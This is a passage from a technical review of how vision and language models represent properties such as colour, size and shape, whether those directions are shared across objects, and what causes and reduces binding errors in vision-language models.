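| dSprites (plain shapes) | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| SVG-World | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.45 |

The second row matters most because success on new combinations is the usual evidence for a shared direction. On 3D Shapes, the untrained encoders pass this test as well as the trained ones. Even a probe on the raw pixels of shrunken pictures scored 0.998 on the properties of 3D Shapes. A shared direction for colour in pictures this simple is therefore weak evidence of what an encoder has learned.

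Training makes more difference when the coloured area is small. In drawings of a single smiling face, Kutluozen and colleagues predicted skin colour equally well from a trained DINOv3 encoder and an untrained one, scoring above 0.85 with both. For eye colour, they scored at least 0.67 with the trained encoder and at most 0.23 with the untrained one.

They also reversed the probe and measured how much of the variation in an encoder's features the properties can explain. On 3D Shapes, the properties explained 67% of the variation in the untrained DINOv3 but only 11% in the trained one. On SVG-World, the properties explained less in the untrained encoder (2%) than in the trained one (19%). In a very plain picture, the listed properties account for most of what changes in the pixels, and an untrained encoder stays close to the pixels, while a trained encoder also represents many other things.

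This seems to conflict with Uselis and colleagues' results, in which trained encoders were closer to a sum than the untrained one. The difference is probably due to rescaling, which makes every direction count equally. Kutluozen and colleagues found that untrained encoders often vary mainly along a few directions, which dominate any measure of total variation. After rescaling, the less orderly directions lower the score.

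On pictures like these, linear probes and geometric measures therefore can't show that training produced the shared colour directions. The steering experiments by Savietto and colleagues do show that the language model has learned to use these directions to name colours, since an untrained model has no sensible answers to redirect. The directions themselves may still come largely from the pixels.

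Kutluozen and colleagues also tested drawings with two faces, placed anywhere in the picture. The probes had to predict the properties of the left and right faces separately. The score for each property stayed below about 0.45, even with the trained encoder, and the untrained encoder again did just as well on skin colour. Some of the drop may come from having to work out which face is on the left. A drop would also be expected if both faces use the same directions for colour, because a single linear readout would then have little information about which face a colour belongs to.

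## Do shared property directions hold for natural categories and for words?

Property directions carry over only partly to new kinds of natural object, and some of what looks like a property direction encodes the object's category. In language, the sum of an adjective's vector and a noun's vector is close to the vector for the whole phrase, even though an adjective's meaning often depends on the noun.

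### Why natural properties are harder to test

Someone who draws coloured shapes can pair every colour with every shape, so that an object's shape gives no information about its colour. In natural objects, properties are correlated. Many of the four-legged things in a collection of photographs are mammals, which also have fur, tails and faces. A linear probe for "has four legs" can therefore score well just by detecting mammals. If it were trained on dogs and horses, such a probe would correctly classify cats as four-legged but would misclassify chairs.

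To find out how much probes depend on this, Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Splits Are Equal*, tested them on objects increasingly unlike those they were trained on. They used photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, such as cats, strawberries and chairs, with yes-or-no labels for attributes such as "has four legs" and "tastes good". Of the 277 attributes, they kept the 211 that they could divide properly between a training set and a test set. They trained one linear probe per attribute on the vectors from an image encoder, and divided the objects in five ways:

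- **Random:** any object could go into either set.
- **Near-synonyms:** a language model picked out very similar objects, such as cup and mug, and both went into the training set.
- **Similarity:** the objects with the closest matches elsewhere in the collection went into the training set.
- **Clusters:** an algorithm grouped the objects by their image vectors, and each group went entirely into one set.
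- **Supercategories:** people had sorted the objects into 53 broad categories, such as containers, and each category went entirely into one set.

Fircă and colleagues measure a probe's selectivity, which is its F1 score minus the F1 expected from random guessing. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right and recall R is the share of the objects with the attribute that the probe finds. Suppose 10% of objects are striped, and a probe finds half of them and is right in half of its "yes" answers. Its F1 is 50 out of 100. Saying "yes" to a random 10% of objects would give an F1 of about 10, so the probe's selectivity is about 40.

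| How the objects were divided | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv3 | Swin-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.6 | 45.0 | 40.0 | 43.2 |
| Near-synonyms | 42.0 | 43.7 | 38.2 | 42.0 |
| Similarity | 40.9 | 42.8 | 36.9 | 39.2 |
| Clusters | 38.6 | 39.9 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Supercategories | 33.2 | 32.1 | 27.1 | 25.1 |

The near-synonym and similarity methods made little difference, probably because they left most objects ungrouped. Fircă and colleagues also tested whether the probes did best on attributes concentrated in one supercategory, which would suggest that the probes were detecting the category. The correlation was 0.37 with random division and 0.36 with the near-synonym and similarity methods, but it fell to 0.12 with clusters and 0.06 with supercategories.

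Much of the property information transfers across categories. When the training and test objects shared no supercategory, CLIP's probes kept 76% of their score and Swin-V2's kept 58%. But the remaining 24% and 42% depended on having related objects in the training set, so a probe's score on randomly divided objects overstates how well it detects the property itself.

The size of the drop is only a rough measure of how much the probes relied on category information. It may overstate this reliance because many attributes are rare, and keeping whole supercategories together sometimes left a smaller share of the objects for training. A property may also look different on different objects, as the legs of a chair and a dog do. The drop may also understate the reliance, because even the strictest division leaves some shortcuts. For example, a probe for "made of metal" trained on tools could succeed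 on vehicles by detecting man-made things.

A probe can also fail to transfer even when the encoder has a shared direction. If nearly all the four-legged things in the training set are mammals, a direction for mammals fits the examples about as well as a direction for four legs, so the probe may learn the mammal direction instead.

### What partial transfer implies

A property's direction can be partly shared between two contexts, and a probe trained in one context gradually loses accuracy in the other as the directions become less similar. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) measures this similarity with a score α, the cosine between the property's directions in the two contexts. For example, α can compare the direction from circle to square among red objects with the same direction among blue ones. Under mild assumptions, α largely determines how well a probe trained on red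 objects works on blue ones.

Suppose that having four legs moves an animal's activations by 4 units, and that other differences between animals add random variation with a standard deviation of 1 unit in every direction. A probe with its boundary halfway between animals with and without four legs misclassifies 2.3% of animals. Now suppose that furniture varies by the same amount, and that having four legs also moves its activations by 4 units, but in a direction with a cosine of 0.5 to the first. The change along the probe's direction is then only 2 units, so the probe misclassifies 16% of furniture even with its boundary moved to the best place for furniture.

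Without that adjustment, the probe could do much worse. Even if α were 1, furniture might have lower values than animals along the probe's direction for reasons unrelated to legs, which would put every chair on the "no" side. The scores of Fircă and colleagues' probes are therefore compatible with directions that are fully shared, partly shared or, for some attributes, not shared at all.

### Seen colours and remembered colours

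Colour can also be tied to an object's category, because many things have a typical colour. A probe that labels a banana "yellow" may detect yellow in the picture or may detect a banana. To separate these possibilities, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, collected up to five pictures each of 708 kinds of object that have one typical, or canonical, colour. They turned the pictures grey and evened out the brightness, so that a yellow object wouldn't stand out by being paler.

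They then trained linear probes on the averaged patch vectors of five encoders to predict each object's canonical colour, and tested the probes on kinds of object absent from the training set. If bananas were in the test set, the probe had to label a grey banana "yellow" without having seen any bananas in training.

In each encoder's best layer, the probes were right for 40% to 44% of the objects, compared with 14% for always naming the most common colour. On the original colour pictures, accuracy was 33 to 40 percentage points higher. Accuracy on grey pictures also rose with encoder size, from 41.8% in the smallest version of DINOv2 to 48.0% in the largest.

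To check whether traces of the original colour had survived the conversion to grey, Chen and colleagues also converted pictures of wrongly coloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. Probes could hardly recover the false colour from these grey pictures, but they could still recover the canonical one. The information must therefore come from the object's identity, or from features such as its texture and material, and not from leftover surface colour.

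The probes' predictions were also linked to the object's identity. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes to identify the object, then checked whether the predicted colour was the canonical colour of the predicted object. The two colours matched in about 55% to 65% of cases in the later layers of four of the encoders.

For the probe to work on a grey banana, the banana's vector must have something in common with the vectors of other yellow things, such as lemons and daffodils. The encoder may represent "yellow" as part of what it has learned about each of them, or the probe may rely on broader similarities, such as leafy things usually being green. Chen and colleagues tested the probe on kinds of object left out of its training, but they kept related kinds in, so the probe tested on bananas could have been trained on other fruit. Dividing the objects by supercategory, as Fircă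 and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

The experiment also doesn't show whether remembered yellow and seen yellow share a direction, because Chen and colleagues trained separate probes for grey and colour pictures. Training a probe on coloured objects and applying it to grey ones would test this. If it labelled grey bananas "yellow", the encoder would be using the same direction for both, and general knowledge about an object's colour could interfere with how the encoder represents its colour in the picture.

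Vision-language models have trouble with such pictures. When Chen and colleagues showed three of them the grey pictures and asked for the object's colour, the models answered "gray" for only 15% to 23% of the objects. But the error could just as well start in the language model, or in how it handles the question. When asked for the object's typical colour, one of the three, PaliGemma, was right for only 4% of the objects, even though probes could read that colour from its activations for 43%.

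Further training can change where in a network a property is easy to read. The vision-language model Molmo contains a version of CLIP that its developers trained further. Probe scores for canonical colour fell from 43.9% in the original CLIP to 36.8% in this version, and scores for object identity fell from 65.0% to 26.2%. Both kinds of information were easier to read again in the layers of Molmo's language model, so a low probe score at one point in a network doesn't mean the information is lost.

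### Using one control on many objects

A more direct test of a shared direction is to change a property of one object and apply the same change to another. *Wizmos* (Zhao, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) did this with the picture generator FLUX.2 [klein]. Each of its controls changes one property of whatever a word in the prompt refers to. For example, a hue control attached to "rose" can make the rose any colour on the colour wheel.

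The control adds an offset to the word's activations h while the model generates the picture:

h′ = h + (‖h‖/√d) δ(c)

Here c is the chosen setting, such as an angle on the colour wheel, and d is the number of dimensions. A small network learns to produce the offset δ(c) for each setting. The factor in front scales the offset to the size of the word's activations. Since δ(c) depends on the setting and not on the word, attaching the control to a new word tests whether the same offset works for a new object.

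Zhao and colleagues fitted each control on some objects, then tested it on the same objects in new scenes, on related objects and on more distant ones. A vision-language model that had played no part in the fitting judged how well the pictures showed the requested change. A score of 1 is the best possible:

| Control | Fitted on | Same objects | Related objects | Distant objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
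| Hue | Nine objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weathering | Bicycle, suitcase, chair | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Fill level | Ten vessels | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Size | Cat, vase, car | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Outline from a sketch | Vase | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Ripeness | Banana | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

For ripeness, the related objects were pears, mangoes and peaches, and the distant ones were tomatoes, strawberries and avocados. On a five-level scale, the typical error was 0.5 levels for bananas and about 1.8 for the other fruit.

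This may be because ripening looks different on different fruit, whereas a change of hue looks much the same on a car and a tent. Zhao and colleagues fitted the control using a scale from "unripe and green" through "very ripe, with brown spots" to "overripe and brown", which suits a banana much better than a strawberry.

But the hue control also had the advantage of being fitted on nine objects, while the ripeness control was fitted only on bananas. This difference in variety can't be the whole explanation, because some controls don't follow that pattern. A horizon-height control fitted only on seascapes worked almost as well on deserts and wheat fields, with its typical error rising only from 6.5% to 7.5% of the picture's height. A colour-palette control fitted on three kinds of clothing did badly on umbrellas, cars and chairs. Fitting a ripeness control on several fruits and a hue control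 on one object would show how much variety matters.

Despite the perfect scores for hue, the objects also differed somewhat in colour. The typical error on the colour wheel was 15 degrees for the original and distant objects, but 30 degrees for the related ones (dogs, jugs and taxis). The offset therefore gives every object roughly the right colour, but not exactly the same one.

One result suggests that a shared offset can have different effects on different objects. Zhao and colleagues fitted the fill-level control on vessels of liquid, but when they used it on a jar of LEGO bricks, it changed the number of bricks. The later layers must have combined the offset with the rest of the prompt to produce a change that suited the contents. So a network can represent a property the same way for every object at one layer, even if the property's meaning depends on the object in later layers.

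### Adjectives as vectors and as matrices

Adjectives raise the same issue, because their meaning often depends on the noun. Red hair is closer to orange than a red car is, and a small elephant is much bigger than a big mouse. *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices* (Baroni and Zamparelli, 2010) points out that "red" describes the outside of a Ferrari, the inside of a watermelon and the signal of a traffic light.

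The simplest way to combine an adjective vector a with a noun vector n is to add them, giving a + n, so the adjective changes every noun vector in the same way. Baroni and Zamparelli instead represent each adjective as a matrix B, a square table of weights, and multiply the noun vector by it, giving Bn, so the adjective's effect can depend on the noun.

Suppose that a noun vector contains two numbers, a typical size and how much that size varies. Let "elephant" be (10, 1) and "dog" be (5, 3). If "small" is the added vector (−2, 0), a small elephant has size 8 and a small dog has size 3. Addition therefore handles one part of the problem well, since a small elephant is still bigger than any ordinary dog. The nouns share a direction of change rather than a fixed size that counts as small.

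However, subtracting 2 is too much for elephants, which vary by only 1, and too little for dogs, which vary by 3. A matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) subtracts each animal's own variation from its size, so a small elephant has size 9 and a small dog has size 2.

In terms of the interaction terms between colours and objects, the matrix account is a compromise between a fully shared property and a separate code for every combination. If B̄ is the average of all the adjectives' matrices and n̄ is the average noun vector, the interaction term for an adjective and a noun is

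(B − B̄)(n − n̄).

This usually isn't zero, but it follows a rule. Once we know the matrix for "small", we can apply it to a noun we have never combined with "small". A property can therefore depend on the object without the network having to learn every combination separately.

Baroni and Zamparelli tested both methods on vectors built by counting which words appear together in 2.83 billion words of text. They used 36 adjectives and 26,440 phrases, such as "historical map" and "young husband". They predicted each phrase's vector from its parts, then ranked about 41,000 words and phrases by their similarity to the prediction. The phrase's real vector had a median rank of 170 with matrices, 257 with addition, and 448 with the noun's vector alone.

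The matrices did better than addition, but the gap is modest given that each matrix had 300 × 300 = 90,000 weights, which Baroni and Zamparelli fitted to other phrases containing the same adjective. Addition needed no fitting. Even so, for 27% of the phrases, the real vector wasn't among the 1,000 closest to the matrix's prediction. Matrices worked best for very common adjectives with many meanings, such as "new", "great" and "large". A noun-dependent account should help most with these adjectives, but they also tended to have more phrases to learn from.

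### Addition in transformer embeddings

Adding word vectors also works well in more recent models. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, tested embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for uses such as search. They combined 25 adjectives for colours, materials, sizes and shapes with 25 nouns to make phrases such as "red ball" and "metal papaya", and compared each phrase's vector with the sum of the vectors for its two words.

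For colour phrases in the Google and Mistral models, the sum was closer to the phrase than either word alone. It was also closer than rewordings such as "ball is red-colored", and almost as close as "red-colored ball". In OpenAI's model, the sum did about as well as the rewordings.

Nagar and colleagues made a fuller comparison on about 9,000 compound words, such as "bookstore". Across the three models, the sum of the two word vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.772 with the compound's real vector. The best of the six methods they tried, a regression that learns how to weight the entries of both word vectors, reached 0.868. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry gave similarities close to zero.

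High similarities can be misleading, though. In BERT, an older language model, the sums had a similarity of 0.891 with the real vectors, higher than in any of the newer models. But BERT's vectors for unrelated compounds were almost as similar to one another, so the figure is weak evidence of how BERT combines words. Nagar and colleagues therefore judged each method by how far its similarities exceeded those between random pairs of compounds. This is still an easier test than Baroni and Zamparelli's ranking, in which the predicted vector for "black dog" has to be closer to the real one than to the vectors for thousands of other phrases.

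The adjective–noun test also favours addition, because Nagar and colleagues chose words whose combinations have transparent meanings. A red ball, for example, is both red and a ball. They averaged the results over many such phrases, so a few in which the noun changes the adjective's meaning would hardly affect the averages. The experiments used finished vectors for isolated phrases, so they don't show how a language model represents "red" in the middle of a sentence.

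Nagar and colleagues also found that addition worked equally well for made-up compounds such as "zoodough", and concluded that this property comes from the models' architecture rather than their training data. That conclusion doesn't follow, because all of the models had been trained. The result shows that the models can combine words in new ways, but measuring how much is due to architecture would require a comparison with untrained models, like the one Kutluozen and colleagues made for image encoders.

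### Applying an adjective correctly

Even if a model's vectors combine neatly, it may not apply an adjective correctly to new nouns. An early example comes from networks that learned "big" and "small" separately for each noun. Pezzelle and Fernández (2019), in *Is the Red Square Big?*, trained networks to judge sentences such as "The white rectangle is a big rectangle" against pictures of coloured shapes. A rectangle counted as big if its area was above the threshold

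T = Max − k(Max − Min),

where Max and Min are the areas of the largest and smallest rectangles in the picture. The value of k was about 0.29, from an experiment on how people use "tall", and varied a little between pictures to imitate the vagueness of such words. If the largest rectangle has an area of 100 and the smallest 40, those above about 83 are big. The same rectangle can therefore be big in one picture and small in another.

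The best network judged 88% of these sentences correctly. Pezzelle and Fernández then trained it again on a subset in which "big" described only circles and rectangles, and "small" described only squares and triangles. It was correct about 85% of the time on new pictures with the same pairings, but only 15% of the time on the opposite pairings, such as "small circle".

Guessing would give 50%, so the network must have been following a consistent rule that was wrong for the new pairings. It apparently answered "true" whenever a circle was large, whether the sentence called it big or small. This rule worked in training because every sentence about a circle contained the word "big", so the network could ignore the adjective. Li and Webb found that training data affected binding in a similar way, with networks relying on shortcuts when each word appeared in only one role.

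The result is mainly of historical interest. Pezzelle and Fernández trained their networks on 8,000 examples with four nouns, whereas a current language model's training data include "big" with thousands of nouns, and "small" with most of the same ones. The experiment shows that networks may not learn a general meaning for "big" if the training data don't require it, but not that they can't learn one.

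Large language models seem to have a different problem. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) compared models' internal states with their answers on tasks about adjective–noun phrases. The internal states reliably reflected how the phrases were built from their parts, but success on the tasks was inconsistent across versions of the models. Some of the difficulty may lie with adjectives that do more than add a property. Nagar and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Carvalho and colleagues that language models were especially inconsistent with these adjectives. "Fake" is an example, since a fake gun isn't a gun, and a vector for a property shared by all fake things wouldn't be enough to explain how the word changes the meaning of "gun".

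## Do shared features cause binding errors, and what reduces them?

Vision-language models make more binding errors when the objects in a picture share features. Overlapping representations inside the models may cause these errors, but most of the evidence for this is correlational. Of the remedies, training a model to point to each object before it answers has worked best. Splitting or cropping the picture helps some models, but replacing patches with object slots has mostly made models worse.

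### The interference hypothesis

If a network uses the same direction to represent red in every object, its vector for a red circle partly matches its vector for a red square. A system that compares a description with all the objects at once may then confuse the circle with the square.

Suppose that the vectors for red, blue, square and circle have length one and are at right angles. To find a red square, the network takes the dot product of r + s with each object's vector. The red square scores 2, red circles and blue squares score 1, and blue circles score 0. Attention converts scores into weights by exponentiating them. If the network first multiplies each score by 4, the red square's share of the attention depends on the distractors (the other objects):

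| Distractors | Attention on the red square |
|---|---|
| 4 red circles and blue squares | 93% |
| 40 red circles and blue squares | 58% |
| 40 blue circles | 99% |

In a conjunctive code, red circles would score 0, as blue circles do, and the share would be at least 99% in every row. But a network with shared features could also reach 99% in the middle row by multiplying the scores by 8 instead of 4. Shared features make the search harder, but they cause errors only if the network can't make its attention sharp enough.

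In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and colleagues call the general problem the "curse of generalization" and use it to explain why people can keep only a few things in mind at once. In one standard task, people see several coloured squares and, after a delay, must say whether the square at a certain place has changed colour. They do much worse with more than four or five squares. A mind with separate codes for colours and places can represent any new combination of them, but those codes overlap between items, so each added item raises the risk of confusion. People can escape the limit by learning special codes for familiar combinations, which is slow, or by processing fewer items at a time.

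*Bound by semanticity*, by Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, proves a version of this trade-off between generalizing and identifying particular items. The result applies to models that can't accurately compare very different items.

### Errors in crowded scenes

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024), Campbell, Rane and colleagues tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found the pattern that the hypothesis predicts. The models always detected the target when it was the only green object, even among 50 distractors. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number of objects grew.

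Campbell and colleagues also had the models describe scenes of 8 to 15 objects. They counted each scene's "feature triplets", sets of three objects where one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, if a triplet consists of a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, a model might wrongly report a yellow X. The models made the most errors on scenes with the most triplets, although the error count included all errors, not just wrong pairings.

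Newer models do much better. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, had models look for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Guessing would give 50%:

| Model | Accuracy with 32 letters |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

Nearly all the errors were missed targets, so the weaker models were not often reporting a red T that wasn't there.

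GPT-5.5 may have avoided interference partly by searching the display in steps. When the target was present, it used about five more reasoning tokens for each added letter, but its token use did not increase when colour alone identified the target. Claude Opus 4.8 was just as accurate, yet it typically used only about five tokens per picture, far too few to list the letters. A model can therefore search at least 32 items with overlapping features without writing out the search.

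Results are worse for smaller models and larger displays. *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,250 people with three lightweight Google models from 2025 on displays of up to 256 items. The target was a plain yellow square, or a yellow cube in three-dimensional scenes. The models made errors less than 5% of the time when the target had a unique colour, but 40% to 50% of the time in large displays with three kinds of distractor that shared features with it. Across 18 conditions, the models' error rates correlated with people's at 0.82.

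The models also had trouble when all the distractors were textured yellow squares, missing the target about half the time in the largest displays. Texture alone identifies the target, so the task doesn't require binding. Interference could still explain the result, since the target shares its colour and shape with every distractor, but the models may instead have failed to make out the texture.

### Mix-ups between objects of one kind

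In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for binding errors on 524 photographs containing groups of three to six objects of the same kind, such as cars or bottles. They asked 9,580 questions, such as "What color is the leftmost car?" They counted a wrong answer as a binding error if it gave the colour or position of another object in the group.

| Model | Correct answers | Misbindings | Share of misbindings from a neighbour |
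|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 75.9% | 13.7% | 83% |
| InternVL3 8B | 76.7% | 14.0% | 85% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 72.3% | 18.6% | 77% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 71.2% | 19.0% | 81% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 54.4% | 34.0% | 79% |

Xu and colleagues emphasize that about 81% of the misbindings came from an object next to the correct one. However, most of the groups had only three objects, and a random mix-up in a row of n objects involves neighbours with probability 2/n, or about 60% on average for these groups. Some questions also mention a neighbour, as in "the car to the right of the red car", which makes its colour an easy wrong answer. The preference for neighbours is probably real, but it is smaller than the 81% figure suggests.

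A shared category can't explain this preference, because all the objects in a group belong to the same category. Imprecise location is a more likely cause, since these models use an object's location to retrieve its features. Some binding errors may therefore have little to do with shared features.

### Does overlap cause the errors?

Savietto and colleagues tested whether the similarity of two objects' vectors predicts errors. They asked models whether a drawing contained a certain coloured shape, such as a purple heart, among 2 to 40 distractors. They also varied how many of the distractors shared either the target's colour or its shape. For each drawing, they found the distractor whose vector was most similar to the target's. They then grouped the drawings by this similarity and correlated it with accuracy:

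| Model | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | −0.90 | −0.83 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.97 | −0.69 |

When a distractor was very similar to the target, the models more often missed a target that was there and reported one that wasn't.

Savietto and colleagues controlled the distractors, so their experiment is good evidence that shared features in the picture cause errors, but the evidence that similar vectors cause them is only correlational. Vectors are more similar when objects share a feature, so the similarity score largely reflects whether the drawing contains a near-miss, such as a purple star when the model is asked about a purple heart. A model that was bad at binding for any reason would also do worse on drawings with near-misses, because when nothing in the drawing is purple, it can rule out a purple heart without knowing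 which colour belongs to which shape.

A better test would compare near-misses with each other, such as a red heart and a blue heart when the target is an orange heart. If overlap is the cause, the red heart should produce more errors. The correlations also look stronger than they would for individual drawings, because averaging within groups removes much of the random variation.

Attention shows a similar pattern. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL pictures with one target and 49 distractors. About a third of the distractors shared the target's colour, a third its shape and a third neither. The model attended more to the distractors that shared a feature. The researchers conclude that this interference causes binding errors, but in this experiment they measured attention without changing it. The extra attention may not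 be interference, since looking at green things and at Ts is a sensible way to find a green T. They also averaged attention over all the pictures, so the result doesn't show whether the model attended more to distractors when it made errors.

Removing distractors gives causal evidence, though this evidence is less specific to shared features. Dev, Sahdev and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Slots*, blacked out everything in a picture except the objects mentioned in the question. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 81.9% on POPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is present, and from 79.3% to 80.2% on CV-Bench, which includes questions about spatial relations. LLaVA-1.5 improved by about one percentage point on each.

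To find out where the interference arises, Dev and colleagues combined image tokens from the original picture with tokens from the blacked-out one. Qwen2.5-VL's POPE score rose to 81.5% when only the background tokens came from the blacked-out picture, and to 79.1% when only the relevant objects' tokens did. Most of the interference therefore seems to happen in the language model, after the encoder has processed the picture.

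However, a separate object detector chose what to black out, which could reveal the answer. If the question is about a remote control and the detector finds none, the whole picture goes black. The experiment also removed all irrelevant objects, whether or not they shared features with the relevant ones.

Assouel and colleagues came closer to a direct test by editing activations in scenes with shared features. Supplying the right location recovered some of the lost accuracy. This shows that poor location signals contribute to the errors, but not that overlapping features weaken those signals. To establish that, researchers would have to change the overlap between two objects' vectors and measure whether the errors changed.

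### Are overloaded neurons to blame?

*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) instead proposes that CLIP's image encoder fails to combine features correctly because individual neurons respond to several unrelated features. One neuron, for example, responded to circles, squares and the colour pink.

The researchers used 500 drawings with 16 features in total: five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each neuron, they counted the features in the 30 drawings that activated it most. They then measured how much each pair of features relied on the same neurons. Pairs with more neurons in common tended to have image vectors that were closer together and easier to misclassify.

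Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues call this correlation weak, and it comes from a single model. Their error measure only checks whether an image vector is closest to the average for the right feature. It counts mistaking pink for red as an error, but it doesn't test binding, which would mean checking whether the model assigns red to the wrong object.

Binding errors can also occur without overloaded neurons. Even if every feature had its own neuron, simply summing the objects' representations would still lose which attribute belongs to which object. At most, overloaded neurons could add noise that makes binding harder.

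### Pointing to one object at a time

People avoid interference by attending to objects in turn, and a language model can do something similar by writing about objects in turn. The vision-language model Molmo can write the coordinates of each object before giving a count. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that as Molmo wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention concentrated on that object, most precisely in layer 19.

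The researchers then replaced Molmo's attention pattern for one object with its pattern for another, which made Molmo more likely to write the other object's coordinates. When the other object came later in Molmo's usual order, Molmo continued from there and skipped the objects in between. When it came earlier, Molmo went on to the objects it had yet to count instead of starting again from that point. The attention patterns therefore control where Molmo points, and the model keeps track of its progress.

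Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether pointing reduces errors by training two versions of Qwen2.5-VL to search for a coloured letter among 50. One version answered directly, while the other wrote each object's coordinates, shape and colour until it found the target. The training pictures contained at most one target, but the test pictures had new combinations of colour and letter and up to 50 copies of the target.

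Both versions were nearly perfect with one target, but only the pointing version stayed accurate with more than one. Extra copies should make the target easier to find, so the direct version had probably learned a narrower rule, such as looking for a single odd item. After training, the pointing version attended much less to distractors.

The researchers also found a large benefit for counting. They trained models on pictures with up to 10 objects and tested them on pictures with 11 to 15. The pointing version still counted well, but the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% for the larger numbers. This is weaker evidence about binding because counting doesn't require matching colours to shapes, and because the direct version never had to answer with a number above 10 during training.

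The coordinates themselves seem to matter. Models did less well when they wrote dots instead of coordinates, or described each object before giving its location, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement. The main drawback is that this training needs written examples of pointing, which Haputhanthri and colleagues consider impractical for a broad range of tasks.

Models without special training get mixed results from listing the objects first. Xu and colleagues had five open models list the objects from left to right, with their colours, before answering. Misbinding fell from 14.0% to 9.7% in InternVL3 and from 19.0% to 15.5% in MiniCPM-V, but changed little in the other three. LLaVA-1.5's overall accuracy dropped from 54% to 32%, so the longer instructions may have been too difficult for it.

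### Splitting and cropping the picture

Another way to reduce interference is to show the model fewer objects at once. Campbell and colleagues used puzzles with three pairs of coloured shapes, shown in one picture or three. Splitting the picture raised GPT-4V's accuracy at naming all the features from 85% to 100%. GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying how the shapes in a pair were related rose from 88% to 98%. But separate pictures also show the model which shapes form a pair, so reduced interference may not be the only reason for the improvement.

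Xu and colleagues cropped each photograph to the object in question, leaving a small margin, and asked for its colour. The table compares misbinding rates on the same set of questions:

| Model | Full picture | Cropped picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 34.3% | 15.2% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14.6% | 12.7% |
| InternVL3 8B | 13.6% | 13.4% |
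| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.2% | 9.0% |

Cropping helped the three models with the most misbinding, but did little for the others or made them slightly worse.

The errors that remain with crops also suggest that the true rate of binding errors is lower than Xu and colleagues' figures, especially for the better models. A crop may include a bit of an overlapping neighbour, but most should contain no other object whose colour the model could report by mistake. Many of the remaining "misbindings" are therefore probably colour-naming errors that happen to match another object in the group. The same kind of error must also occur with full pictures, where it would be counted as a binding error.

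### Do object slots help?

Campbell and colleagues suggested that slots might reduce binding errors in vision-language models. A slot-based encoder groups an image's patches and produces one vector per group, ideally with one group per object.

Dev and colleagues tested four slot methods built on the DINO and DINOv2 encoders. They connected each method to several language models, trained the combined models to answer questions about pictures, and compared them with models that received ordinary patch vectors. The models with patch vectors nearly always did better, with a few exceptions on CV-Bench. For example, with the smallest language model, the version using a slot method called GLASS scored 46.7% on CV-Bench, while the version using patch vectors scored 44.3%.

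The gap was largest on RefCOCO, where the model must locate the object a phrase describes. With the language model Vicuna-7B, DINOv2's patches scored 67.4% on the main part of the test, while the three slot methods built on DINOv2 scored between 35.5% and 45.1%. Using 64 or 144 slots instead of the usual seven improved results only slightly on other tests.

These benchmarks measure how useful slots are in general rather than how well they prevent binding errors. POPE only tests whether a model can tell if an object is present. RefCOCO is closer to a binding test, because a phrase may have to distinguish between similar objects, but it also requires precise locations, which slots represent poorly. A fairer test of binding would use pictures with swapped attributes or near-misses.

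To find out why slots did worse, Dev and colleagues kept the groups of patches that two of the methods had found, but replaced each slot vector with the average of DINOv2's patch vectors in that group. The table shows the results with Vicuna-7B:

| Input to the language model | POPE | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All patches | 86.8% | 59.2% |
| Seven DINOSAUR slots | 82.6% | 56.5% |
| Patch averages for the DINOSAUR groups | 82.4% | 56.2% |
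| Seven FT-DINO slots | 82.3% | 55.5% |
| Patch averages for the FT-DINO groups | 83.0% | 58.5% |

FT-DINO divides pictures into objects more accurately than DINOSAUR, but its slots did slightly worse than DINOSAUR's. With patch averages instead of slots, FT-DINO's groups did better. Separating objects accurately therefore seems to help if the vectors keep enough information about each object. FT-DINO's slots had lost some of that information. A linear probe identified the object's category 49% of the time from a slot and 61% of the time from a patch average.

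## Do sparse autoencoders find separate properties or combinations?

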